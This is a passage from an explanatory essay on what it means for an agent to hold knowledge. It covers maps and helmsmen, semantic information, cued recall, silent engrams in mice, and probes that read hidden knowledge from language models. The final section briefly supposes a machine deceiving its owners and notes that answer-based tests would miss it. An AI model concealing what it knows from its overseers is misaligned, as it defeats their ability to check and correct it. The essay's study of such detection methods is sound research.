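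These drops seem alarming only if every possible world counts equally. If we weight the worlds by how probable they are on the evidence, learning improves average performance in both examples, because the computer has strong evidence that the satellite is at position 37 and most people have good evidence that search engines are usually right. The agent gives up success in worlds it has reason to think are not actual. Flint describes this as gradual commitment to more specific states of the world.

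It also explains why the test fails to detect unused knowledge. An agent's performance becomes sensitive to the coast only when the agent has committed to some way of acting, and nobody commits to anything based on a map they don't consult. Flint concludes that we should be able to recognize knowledge that accumulates without being used, or else understand why we can't. Charlie Steiner suggested that we count the map as knowledge because we expect maps to have readers. If so, the natural way to fix the test is to ask what a reader could do with the map.

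### What the helmsman could do with the map

The reader who imagined 10,000 hours of ships' video gave a definition that is a repair of this kind. It says that a region R contains knowledge about a feature X to the extent that an agent A can condition its behavior on X by observing R rather than X itself. A conditions on R if changing R changes what A does. For example, a helmsman conditions on a map if redrawing it would change how they steer.

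The reader first defined actual use. A uses the knowledge in R about X if:

1. A conditions on R.
2. A reaches some target from a range of starting situations, and the range would be smaller if A did not condition on R.
3. If A also conditioned on X directly, the range would not grow much.
4. If A did not condition on R, conditioning on X directly would make the range grow a lot more.

In the reader's example, the target is to get a ship to a village on time. Suppose the village is at the harbor, which is in one of four bays, and the ship has time to enter only one. A helmsman who has no map and can't see the coast succeeds in one case out of four. With an accurate map, they succeed in all four, and also seeing the coast doesn't help. Without the map, seeing the coast would raise their success from one case to four. The helmsman therefore meets every condition.

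The last two conditions ensure that the record substitutes for the coast. Suppose the ship can't hold a course without a compass, so it never arrives without one, but arrives one time in four with one. The compass satisfies condition 2, but seeing the coast would still help a great deal, so the compass fails condition 3. If the target is a buoy far out at sea, a fuel gauge may help the ship reach it. But seeing the coast wouldn't help with or without the gauge, so the gauge fails condition 4.

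A sheet that shows only "north" or "south" lets the helmsman succeed in two cases out of four. Strictly, it fails condition 3, but it seems to contain some knowledge of the coast. The definition says "to the extent that", so we could give partial credit. The reader didn't give a formula for this, but the sheet adds one successful case and seeing the coast would add three, so the sheet might get a third of the credit of a full map.

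To measure possible rather than actual use, the reader tentatively allowed small changes to R or A, such as moving the map onto the ship. But a helmsman navigating on the other side of the world would ignore the map even if it were on board, because it is irrelevant to the voyage. For the map to be used, we would have to change the helmsman's goal, which is a change to the agent. The reader left this problem unsolved.

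This seems a minor obstacle for a person. Somebody could hire the helmsman to sail to the harbor, and the helmsman would steer by the map using the eyesight and training they already have. Goals are harder to separate from abilities in the kart's controller, because its goal is built into its program and a new goal might require a new program.

### Information as a constraint on choice

John Wentworth, commenting on Flint's post, described a model that avoids this problem at first. In the model, an agent chooses an action for every possible state of the world, subject to constraints such as a budget. Missing information is another constraint, which requires the agent to act the same way in any two worlds it can't tell apart. For example, a medieval smith might want to treat iron differently depending on its composition, but a smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them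 alike. A piece of paper with a different symbol for each kind removes this constraint, provided the smith can act on the symbols.

We can measure how far a record loosens the constraints on an agent by counting the plans the agent can carry out. A plan for the ship specifies which of the four bays to enter for each of the four possible positions of the harbor, so there are 4⁴, or 256, plans. A crew with no information must enter the same bay whatever the harbor's position, which leaves 4 plans. A crew with the north-or-south sheet can choose one bay for the northern positions and one for the southern, which gives 4², or 16, plans. A crew with an accurate map can carry out all 256. Sailors who cannot reach the sunken map still have 4, and the recorder likewise adds no plans for the kart's controller.

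We can make this comparison without knowing the crew's goal. Whether they want to enter the harbor or avoid it, they can do at least as well with the full map as with the north-or-south sheet, because any plan they can follow with the sheet they can also follow with the map.

However, some records can't be ranked this way. Suppose another sheet shows only whether the harbor is in the inner or the outer bay of its pair. It also allows 16 plans, but mostly different ones. Both sheets carry 1 bit, yet a crew that only has to decide whether to sail north or south needs the first sheet and has no use for the second. Which sheet is more useful depends on what the crew is trying to do.

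The model also doesn't account for the computation needed to use a map. An encrypted map distinguishes the four worlds as well as a plain one does, so all 256 plans satisfy the constraint even for a crew that can't decrypt it. To exclude plans that the crew can't work out, the model needs a limit on computation, like the one in the definition of usable information.

### Access that depends on the task

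An agent may be able to use the same information for one task but not for another. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the example of a reverse phone book, which lists people by number instead of by name. Hackers prized these books in the early 1980s because they could look up the name behind a number and use it to win the person's trust. An ordinary phone book has the same listings. If it has 100,000 of them, a reader can find a number from a name in about 17 steps by repeatedly halving the part left to search. Finding a name from a number means checking about 50,000 listings on average.

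People can also have information that they can use for one task but not another. Elga and Rayo describe Jack, who can't remember the name of the person in apartment 23-H. But if someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", although they know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. In a real case, a patient with brain damage couldn't report the angle of a slot or turn a card to match it. When someone asked her to put the card into the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached out.

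Elga and Rayo therefore replace a single list of what an agent knows with an access table. Each row has a choice situation and the information that is immediately available to the agent in that situation. If we treat the whole recording kart as one agent, its table could include these rows:

| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| Steering into the next corner | Nothing about which way it turns |
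| Responding to a download request | The direction of all ten corners |

This describes the kart better than a single statement that it does or doesn't know the track. But Elga and Rayo use the tables to predict behavior only for agents that use their information to further their goals, and responding to a download request probably doesn't further any goal the kart has.

They also reject the rule that an agent believes any information available in at least one row of the table. They prefer to ascribe a belief when the table predicts enough of the behavior people normally expect from someone with that belief. The kart would probably not count as believing information it can access only during downloads.

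If the table had a separate row for every possible question, it would only list an agent's responses without explaining them. If it had too few rows, it couldn't represent Jack's one-way memory. Elga and Rayo look for a balance between covering as much behavior as possible and describing it systematically. They don't require the rows to correspond to parts of the brain, so the same table could describe two agents with very different internal structures. This is a drawback for Flint's purpose, because someone inspecting a machine's internals wouldn't know where to look for a row.

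The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that some failures don't come from a lack of information. A chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate doesn't seem to be imagining an impossible position in which the move was safe. The player's problem is "one of access, not ignorance". Schwarz thinks models that divide a mind into fragments are promising but still too crude. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts them with an approach that explains limited access by how a thinker processes representations. The phone book takes a lot of work to search by number even though it isn't divided into fragments, so the second approach seems to fit it better.

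An access table doesn't include a goal, but we need one to connect the table with behavior. Elga and Rayo's later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), gives each choice situation its own set of probabilities and has the agent choose whatever maximizes expected utility. Inferring the table from behavior also requires assumptions about what the agent wants. If Jack says he can't remember who lives in 23-H, he may have forgotten, or he may be protecting the resident's privacy.

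### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, measure knowledge by its effect on survival. They define semantic information as the part of a system's mutual information with its environment that the system needs to keep existing.

Suppose we have many copies of a system, each in its own environment. Write x for the initial state of the system, y for that of the environment, and p(x, y) for the probability of each combination. We let each pair run for a time τ and measure the system's viability, or how well it has maintained its existence. Then we start again, but match the systems with environments at random. This replaces p(x, y) with p(x)p(y), which removes the correlations between systems and environments but keeps the distribution of each. If viability is lower in the second run,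 the correlations were helping the systems survive.

For example, if we swap rocks between fields, they will be no more likely to crumble over the next year. If we move a hurricane to another patch of warm ocean, it will be about as strong an hour later as if we had left it in place. But birds that have stored food for the winter will be more likely to die if we put them in forests where the food is hidden in other places. The birds' memories therefore help them survive, while the imprints on a rock do almost nothing to preserve it, however many bits they carry.

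To find out how many bits matter, Kolchinsky and Wolpert partly scramble the correlations. They treat some states of the environment as the same, so the system no longer has information that distinguishes them, and look for the most thorough scrambling that doesn't change viability. The mutual information that remains is the amount of semantic information.

In one of their simulations, an agent starts in the middle of five locations in a row. One location, chosen at random, has food, and the agent knows which, so it has log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information about the food. It can eat any food within one step of it. It therefore doesn't need to know which of the middle three locations has the food, and scrambling those distinctions has no cost. What remains is whether the food is at the left end (probability 1/5), in the middle three (3/5) or at the right end (1/5):

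−(1/5 log₂ 1/5 + 3/5 log₂ 3/5 + 1/5 log₂ 1/5) ≈ 1.37 bits

So about 1.37 of the agent's 2.32 bits are semantic information. In a more extreme example, a system has 1,001 bits of information about its environment, but only one of them, the location of the food, affects its survival.

This method only compares how the birds fare with and without the right memories, so no outside reader has to decode the bird's memory or know which part of its brain stores the locations. The measure also has a direction, unlike mutual information. A bacterium that swims toward nutrients has semantic information about them, but the nutrients have none about the bacterium.

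The recording kart resembles the system with 1,001 bits, except that it has no useful bit. If we swapped its drive for one from another track, the kart would keep bumping along as before, so the recording contains no semantic information for it.

To test the map, we can treat the ship and its crew as the system and swap maps among ships exploring different coasts. If more ships then hit rocks, the maps had semantic information for them. Swapping one sunken map for another affects no ship, and the paper lasts equally long either way. For the doomed ship, the result depends on τ. If the map helps the ship avoid a reef in the hour before the storm, it has semantic information over that hour, but it has none over a year because the ship sinks whichever map it carries.

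Kolchinsky and Wolpert's partial scrambling shows which facts matter to the system but not which region stores them. Swapping only the maps identifies a region, but this test fails if the crew has two copies of the map and can recognize a wrong one. Swapping either copy alone then makes no difference, so neither seems to matter, although losing both might be fatal.

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the idea to a simulated forager and measured its viability by its expected lifetime. The forager burns fuel as it moves, turns toward food it detects within a distance R, and can collect food within a shorter distance r. They added errors to its sensor's direction readings and simulated 10,000 lifetimes at each of 200 levels of error.

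Small errors barely affected the forager's lifetime, but it fell sharply once errors were large enough to make the forager miss food. If R is twice r, the forager can be off by up to 30 degrees and still pass close enough to any food it detects. It therefore only needs to narrow the direction from 360 degrees to a range of 60, which takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, per detection. Greater accuracy requires more bits but barely extends the forager's lifetime. The result also depends on the surroundings, since a forager that comes across more food than it burns is effectively immortal even with a useless sensor.

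Survival is a narrow standard for the other examples. On a track with soft walls, a planning kart would lose time but survive if its model were scrambled, so the intact model would not count as knowledge. Similarly, a robot vacuum cleaner might have a detailed model of its owners' psychology that makes no difference to how long it lasts.

### Must a goal be named?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to theories that define meaningful information by a goal that a scientist assigns to a system, because the information is then meaningful to the scientist, not to the system. But they acknowledge that in their own theory, the scientist chooses how to measure viability. They use low entropy, meaning that the system stays concentrated in a small share of its possible states. They point out that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a system could keep its entropy low without keeping its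 identity.

They still prefer viability to an ordinary goal because it applies to any physical system, nearly every goal requires survival, and we might eventually derive the right measure from a system's own dynamics. In *The Physics of Life* (2025), Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, go further and call viability an "emergent property" of those dynamics. This seems too strong, because entropy and expected lifetime, as measures of viability, could give different answers for the same system, and somebody still has to choose between them. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) broadens the definition to information that a system needs to "achieve its goal or maintain its existence". That makes sense for a medical device, but it brings back the assigned goal.

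Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, drops viability altogether. We scramble some information and compare the probabilities of the whole system's possible states after a time τ with what they would have been otherwise. The score is

D(p, p̂) / number of bits scrambled

where p and p̂ are the probabilities without and with the scrambling, and D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different they are. In Bartlett's example, an archaeologist digs up an ancient Egyptian text with a formula for an elixir of life. Destroying the text would remove many possible futures for humanity, so it scores highly even though its information does nothing for the text's own survival.

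The sunken map is a problem for this definition. If we scramble its ink, the ink will still be different a year later, so the state of the whole system will also differ, even if nobody ever reads the map. Taken literally, the measure assigns a positive score to any record that lasts. We could avoid this by comparing only the rest of the world, which would give the sunken map a score close to zero, but we would still have to choose τ and which information to scramble. The measure also counts only differences, so it does not distinguish records that help someone from records that harm them.

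*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) shows that even a complete account of the information flowing through a controller can't settle that question. The controller must match its output to a random bit. The signal passes through a sensor, a memory and an actuator, with error rates of 10%, 5% and 10%. One version acts on what is in memory, and the other does the opposite. The same amount of information passes through each stage in both versions, because reversing every bit loses no information. But the first version succeeds 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%. If the task were to produce the opposite bit, their success rates would swap.

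Information is nevertheless necessary for success. LuValle and colleagues prove that if a controller fails with probability ε, where ε is below 1/2, each stage must carry at least

1 − h(ε) bits

where h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answers have probabilities ε and 1 − ε. For the controller that succeeds 78.8% of the time, the minimum is about 0.25 bits. The proof assumes that the random bit is unpredictable and has no other route to the output. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) similarly derives a lower bound on the model of the world that an agent implicitly needs for optimal behavior. Good performance can therefore show that an agent has information, but poor performance doesn't show that it lacks any.

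We can describe what an agent could do with a record without naming a goal. Wentworth's model lists the plans that the record makes possible, and we can add a limit on computation to exclude plans that the agent couldn't work out. The helmsman on the other side of the world then counts as able to steer by the map, whether or not they want to. We do need a goal to rank records that make different plans possible, or to say whether using a record would benefit the agent.

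For the robot vacuum cleaner, it seems better not to name a goal, because the owner doesn't know what the machine is trying to do. But the owner would then also count a lot of harmless knowledge, such as the way back to the charging dock.

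## Experiments on content that is stored but not retrieved

An agent that performs badly may still carry the information it needs. We can check this in the recording kart by reading its drive, but we can't read a person's memory of a word list because we don't know how the brain encodes it. Experimenters therefore leave the record unchanged and try a different way of retrieving it. If the new method works where the usual one failed, the content was probably already there. Researchers have done this with people, mice and language models, and each time they have had to ask whether the new method itself supplied the content.

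### Words that come back with a cue

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called information available if it is still in a person's memory, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the test conditions. They suspected that when people fail to recall a word they heard a few minutes ago, the word is often available but not accessible.

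They tested 948 high-school students in the Toronto area and used the results of 929. Each student heard a recorded list of 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped into categories of one, two or four words. The category name came before its words, as in "crimes" followed by "treason" and "theft". The students had to remember the words but not the category names. Immediately afterwards, half the students in each class got a booklet that listed the category names, and the other half got one with numbered blank lines.

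The students with the category names recalled more words from all nine types of list, and the difference was statistically significant for eight. The difference was largest for the 48-word list with one word per category. Students recalled roughly 35 of these words with the names and 16 without, a gain of 126%.

Both halves of a class had heard the same recording under the same conditions without knowing how the test would work, so what they had stored should have been the same on average until they opened their booklets. The students with blank lines must have had many more words in memory than they could write down. A second test supported this. When these students got the category names, they recalled more than on the first test for every type of list but one. Trying again didn't seem to help by itself, since the students who had the names both times averaged 21.17 words on the first test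 and 21.20 on the second.

Guessing could also explain the gain. A student who sees "four-footed animals" might write "cow" without remembering it from the list. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this with published data on which words people think of when they hear a category name. On one list of 24 words, students with the names wrote down 3.1 more words, right or wrong, than students without them. If the extra words had been guesses, they would have included about 0.16 correct words, but the actual gain was 1.7. Guessing falls further short on the list of 48 words. Students without the names missed about 32 words, and a typical word on any of the lists had at most about an 8% chance of coming to mind from its category. Guessing at all 32 would have produced two or three correct words, but the gain was almost 20.

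A subtler rival explanation is that students thought of several animals and recognized one from the list. Their general knowledge would then have supplied the word, and their memory of the list would only have confirmed it. This would still require some stored information about the word, but perhaps not enough to produce it. A later experiment in the same series counts against this explanation. People studied each word next to a weakly related word. At the test, the weakly related word helped a great deal, but the studied word's strongest associate, which they had not seen while studying, helped no more than having no cue. If people were generating candidates and checking them, the strongest associate should have been the better cue, because it brings the right candidate to mind more often.

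Memory researchers still distinguish availability from accessibility, but they now think accessibility depends on how well a cue matches the way the person stored the item. It also varies from one attempt to the next. When Endel Tulving tested people three times in a row on one list, only about half the words came up on all three tests. An item is therefore accessible only relative to a cue and an occasion, much as content is extractable only relative to an agent.

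Availability is not quite the same as intrinsic content, however. Tulving and Pearlstone counted a word as available if memory held enough information to reproduce it. Somebody who remembers only that a word was short has some information about the list, but the word isn't available to them in this sense. Students also failed to recall about 13 of the 48 words even with the category names. Tulving and Pearlstone left open whether those words were lost from memory or whether a better cue might have brought some of them back.

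### Memories that come back with light

A mouse that receives electric shocks in a chamber will usually freeze when it returns there the next day. It freezes much less if an experimenter gives it, right after the shocks, a drug that blocks protein production. The standard explanation was that the drug stops a fragile new memory from becoming stable.

In 2015, neuroscientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a test of whether any of the memory survives. They used mice in which recently active brain cells make a protein that causes them to fire under blue light. A drug in the food blocks this labeling, so the researchers withdrew it about a day before the shocks. Blue light could then reactivate cells that had been active when the mouse learned to fear the chamber. Neuroscientists call these engram cells. According to the review *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*,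 engram cells are active while an animal acquires a memory and again when it retrieves that memory.

After the shocks, some mice got the protein-blocking drug and others got salt water. The main test then took three days:

| Day | Test | Mice given salt water | Mice given the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return to the shock chamber | Froze | Froze much less |
| 2 | Different chamber, light off | Did not freeze | Did not freeze |
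| 2 | Different chamber, light on | Froze | Froze equally |
| 3 | Return to the shock chamber | Froze | Froze much less |

Each group had only about ten mice, but the researchers found the same pattern with a second drug, with cells in two other parts of the brain, and in a test where mice could avoid the part of a box where the light came on. The light also worked eight days after the shocks. The day 3 result shows that the light hadn't repaired the usual route.

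In untreated mice, the labeled cells had stronger incoming connections than their neighbors. In mice given the drug, this difference was gone, but the labeled cells still connected preferentially to labeled cells in the next region along. The researchers proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory, and that strengthening the connections lets natural cues reach it. On this view, the drug affects the memory roughly as sinking affected the map, although we don't know whether the pattern of connections is the whole record.

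*Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* introduced the name "silent engrams" for cells that light can activate but natural cues can't. Researchers have since found similar effects with other kinds of forgetting. In *Extinction-restraint intervention eradicates fear memory encoded in BLA engram cells*, three days of training taught mice to stop freezing, but light on the labeled amygdala cells made the mice freeze again. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* lists an experiment in which light brought back adult mice's forgotten memories from infancy.

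Some neuroscientists think much ordinary forgetting may leave memories stored but not retrieved. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* (Gisquet-Verrier, 2022) summarizes a proposal by Ryan and Frankland that we forget because connections between engram cells weaken, which makes the cells harder to reach. If so, some forgetting should be reversible.

### Retrieving a response or creating one

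Perhaps the light produces fear directly, without retrieving a memory of the chamber. Freezing is a very simple response, and the light makes many cells fire at once in a way that probably never happens naturally. The activity may also spread to other cells.

Some controls make the simplest version of this objection unlikely. Light on labeled cells had no effect on mice that had explored the chamber without any shocks, although there were only four of these mice in each group. *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* reports a finer comparison, in which experimenters labeled cells that were active at different moments of one training session and activated them a day later in a neutral chamber. Mice froze if the cells had been active during the shock or during freezing, but not if they had been active before the shock or while the mouse wasn't freezing.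 The number of labeled cells was similar in all the groups, so it matters which cells the light activates.

But this also fits the idea of an alarm button. We would most expect the cells active before the shock to have recorded what the chamber was like, yet activating them had no visible effect. The cells that led to freezing when activated had been active during the shock or the fear itself, and they may do this without holding any information about the place.

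Another part of the MIT experiment is better evidence that some information about the place survives the drug. The researchers let mice explore a chamber without shocks, labeled the active cells, and gave some of the mice the protein-blocking drug. Later they shocked the mice while activating the labeled cells with light. The mice then froze in the first chamber, where they had never been shocked, but not in another chamber. Those that had received the drug showed this pattern as much as the others. Their labeled cells must therefore have had some connection with the first chamber, and being there must have activated enough of that connection to cause fear.

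This result also shows that stimulation can help create a fear. The light and the shock together made the mice afraid of a chamber where nothing bad had happened to them, but the information about which chamber to fear came from what they had stored. The review of engrams in fear and reward lists an earlier experiment of this kind under false memories.

The objection is weaker still if a recovered memory works without light. *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* describes mice that failed to recognize another mouse because they had lost sleep after meeting it. Mice normally spend more time exploring a stranger than a cagemate. In a test two days after light stimulation, with no further help, the mice spent no more time exploring the mouse they had met than exploring a cagemate, so they seemed to recognize it. The experimenters had expected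 the mice to also need a drug to make the recovery last, but light alone was apparently enough.

The result is evidence of retrieval only if the same mice still explored a real stranger more, because stimulation might otherwise have made every mouse seem familiar or less interesting. The experimenters suggest that the stimulation may act like a new learning event. Even if it does, it need not have supplied the memory. Someone who rereads faded notes and writes them out again is also learning, but the content still comes from the notes.

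### Answers that a language model does not give

Researchers can read a language model's entire record, since they can copy every number in the network, but they still don't know the code. Language models are therefore a good test of Flint's hope that people could find out what a machine knows without relying on its answers.

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before producing each token, the network calculates long lists of numbers called hidden states and uses them to give every possible next token a probability. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a particular fact from the hidden states, without changing the language model. A linear probe bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden states.

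Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to compare what a model has stored with what it shows. They start with a question and a set of plausible answers, some right and some wrong. A scoring method gives each answer a number, and the model's knowledge according to that method is

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

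A scoring method is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it may also use the hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label, all of which are hard to guess. For each question, the model generated 1,000 answers by random sampling and one more by choosing the most probable token at each step. The researchers added the correct answer from the database if it was missing. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong.

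Two of the three external methods were based on the probability that the model would generate the answer. The third asked the model whether the answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "True". The internal method was a linear probe trained on other questions.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The scores for one of the models, Gemma 2 9B, were as follows:

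| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. When the answers are ranked by the probability of generating them, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1.

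The probe's K was higher than that of the best external method for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the best external method ranked half the pairs correctly, a gap of that size would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 7.2% of questions, the model never generated a right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the database's answer a probability below 1%, but the probe ranked every right answer above all the wrong ones. Such cases limit what repeated attempts can achieve. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the candidates whenever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%.

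However, a perfect K is weaker than it sounds, because K depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. In the bus example, the probe gave "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being right and "Volvo Buses" slightly under 50%. The model couldn't name the manufacturer, and the probe rated every answer as more likely wrong than right, but K was still perfect because the correct answers scored higher than the wrong ones.

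The external side of the comparison also depends on which methods the researchers tried, because the definition covers all external methods and they could test only three. Asking the model whether an answer is correct worked better than the other two in every case, and is the main reason Llama's gap is small. A better question might shrink the gap further, and the same knowledge would then count as less hidden even though the model hadn't changed.

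### Whether the probe does the work

Suppose we replaced the linear probe with a large network trained on most of the web. The hidden states carry a lot of information about the question, so the network could infer the question and answer it from its own memory, even if the language model did not store who makes the bus. This is the problem of the decoder that contains the answer. A strong probe might also derive the answer by a long calculation that the language model never performs.

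Researchers therefore usually keep probes simple, but a simple probe can miss content that is there, as the linear reader did when it got nothing from the three bits about a corner. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes a related point about comparing two networks, whose internal states can look different to a reader limited to simple transformations but equivalent to a more flexible one. So a probe measures usable information, and there doesn't seem to be a strength at which it reveals exactly what the model has and adds nothing.

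The probe in the hidden-knowledge experiments is among the weakest kinds of probe. Gekhman and colleagues also removed test questions from the training set and took steps to prevent other overlaps, so the probe couldn't have learned the test answers during training. It seems very unlikely that the name of the bus's manufacturer came from the probe.

The probe might still have picked up on something other than truth. The right answers in its training set were the model's first choices and exactly matched the database. The wrong ones came from sampling at a setting that makes a model's output more erratic. A probe could do fairly well on such a set by learning what a tidy database entry looks like, and the answers the researchers added to the test were database entries. This couldn't explain how the probe chooses between two equally tidy names, but it might explain some of the 7.2%. A useful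 check would be to run the same probe on a model trained without the relevant facts. If the probe did equally well, the facts would have to be coming from somewhere else.

Probes can also succeed by detecting that a question is difficult. If a model gets most questions about obscure people wrong, a probe can predict many of its errors by detecting that a person is obscure, without finding any trace of the right answer. Several studies from 2026 suggest that this affects probe results. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about 3 percentage points over predictions from features of the prompt, a gain within the range of noise. The paper argues that a model has to represent its own decision to refuse a question, but need not represent whether its answer matches the world.

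*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found small but real gains from adding hidden states to signals from the output. It measured how often a method scores a randomly chosen case of one kind above a randomly chosen case of the other kind, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised this figure by about 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for another. On the other task, it rose by less than 0.005, partly because the output signals alone were already nearly perfect.

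Results change when researchers compare answers to the same question, because the question's difficulty is then the same for both. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions across different questions after accounting for difficulty, but still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. K also compares answers to the same question, so difficulty doesn't confound it the way it confounds many other probing results.

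The issue doesn't seem settled. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reported that a very simple probe, calculated from 50 labeled examples, detected wrong answers better than the model's own probabilities did. The probe scored 0.693 and the probabilities scored 0.578, on a scale from 0.5 to 1. The paper's title has since changed to "Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not".

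### Getting the answer out without a probe

Two further studies from 2026 avoid probes and change what the model reads, which makes them more like the experiment with the Toronto students.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model, given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, can either complete the sentence or answer a question placed after the passage. One success is enough. They count a fact as known if the model can answer four questions about it without the passage, two in the original direction and two in reverse. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played its first show, but not which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

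The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts directly. When the models could write out intermediate reasoning first, the share they failed to recall fell to 11% or 12%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and no more than 20% of those it hadn't encoded. The questions don't require a chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mostly helps the model find what it has stored.

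One rival explanation is that the passage gives the answer away. The researchers tried to choose facts that a reader couldn't guess from the passage, and they didn't let the models reason during this part of the test. A bigger concern is that a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would meet the first standard 99% of the time and the second only 66% of the time. That is a gap of 33 percentage points even if the passage made no difference. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so this calculation overstates the problem, but some of the gap probably comes from the definitions.

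Their results on reverse questions are harder to explain in this way. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions about encoded facts and 74% of reverse ones. When the models were given several options to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. The models could recognize answers they couldn't produce, as people often can.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the right answer as a cue and let them continue. They left out single-token answers, since the cue would then be the whole answer. On English questions, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token made the models less accurate.

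The first token of an answer is a strong hint, and someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may well say "Paris" after hearing that it starts with P. To test for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions that had the same type of answer, and gave the model each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer. They used questions for which the right first token was not among the model's likely choices, and compared cases in which the model had originally assigned the two tokens about equal probability. If the right token worked only as a hint, the model should have continued both tokens with equal confidence. The four models they tested continued the right token more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

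So the models contained some information about the right answer beyond what the token supplied, though 60% to 67% is not very far from chance. They were also poor at using it on their own. When Sok and colleagues had one model try 36 first characters and pick the continuation it was most confident about, the gain was small because the model usually picked its original wrong start.

Neither study would help much with a machine that might be deceiving its owners, because both rely on what the model writes. A probe doesn't rely on this when it is in use, but somebody has to train it on examples with known answers. Gekhman and colleagues chose questions that the model had answered correctly, because they needed cases where it probably had the information. The owner of the robot vacuum cleaner could train a probe to read from the machine's memory which person is in the room, because the owner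 can check that. Training a probe to read a model of the owner's psychology would be harder, since the owner may not know what such a model would contain or which examples to label.

### What a second route can show

A category name, a beam of light and a probe each provide another way to get at a record. Tests that use them directly measure extractable content, whether the agent is a student, a mouse or a researcher. By the data processing inequality, the content recovered is also a lower limit on the record's intrinsic content, provided that the retrieval method didn't add it. The limit may not hold if the student guessed, the light created fear artificially or the probe was powerful enough to supply the content itself.

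The lower limit can be very low. Whether a mouse freezes under the light reveals at most 1 bit about its past, namely whether it received shocks. The mouse may also have stored the smell of the chamber and the layout of its walls, but the test does not measure this.

Measuring intrinsic content directly would require knowing how probable each record is in each possible world. For the students, somebody would have to record the state of many brains after many different lists. We can read every number in a language model, but one copy doesn't show how those numbers would have differed if another company had made the bus. To find out, we would have to train the model again on text from a world where that was true. Researchers could do this with small models and invented facts, but they could hardly do it for everything a large model was trained on.

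Failing to find a second route also doesn't show that the content is absent. Before researchers could label engram cells and activate them with light, mice given the drug looked just like mice that had never formed a lasting memory.
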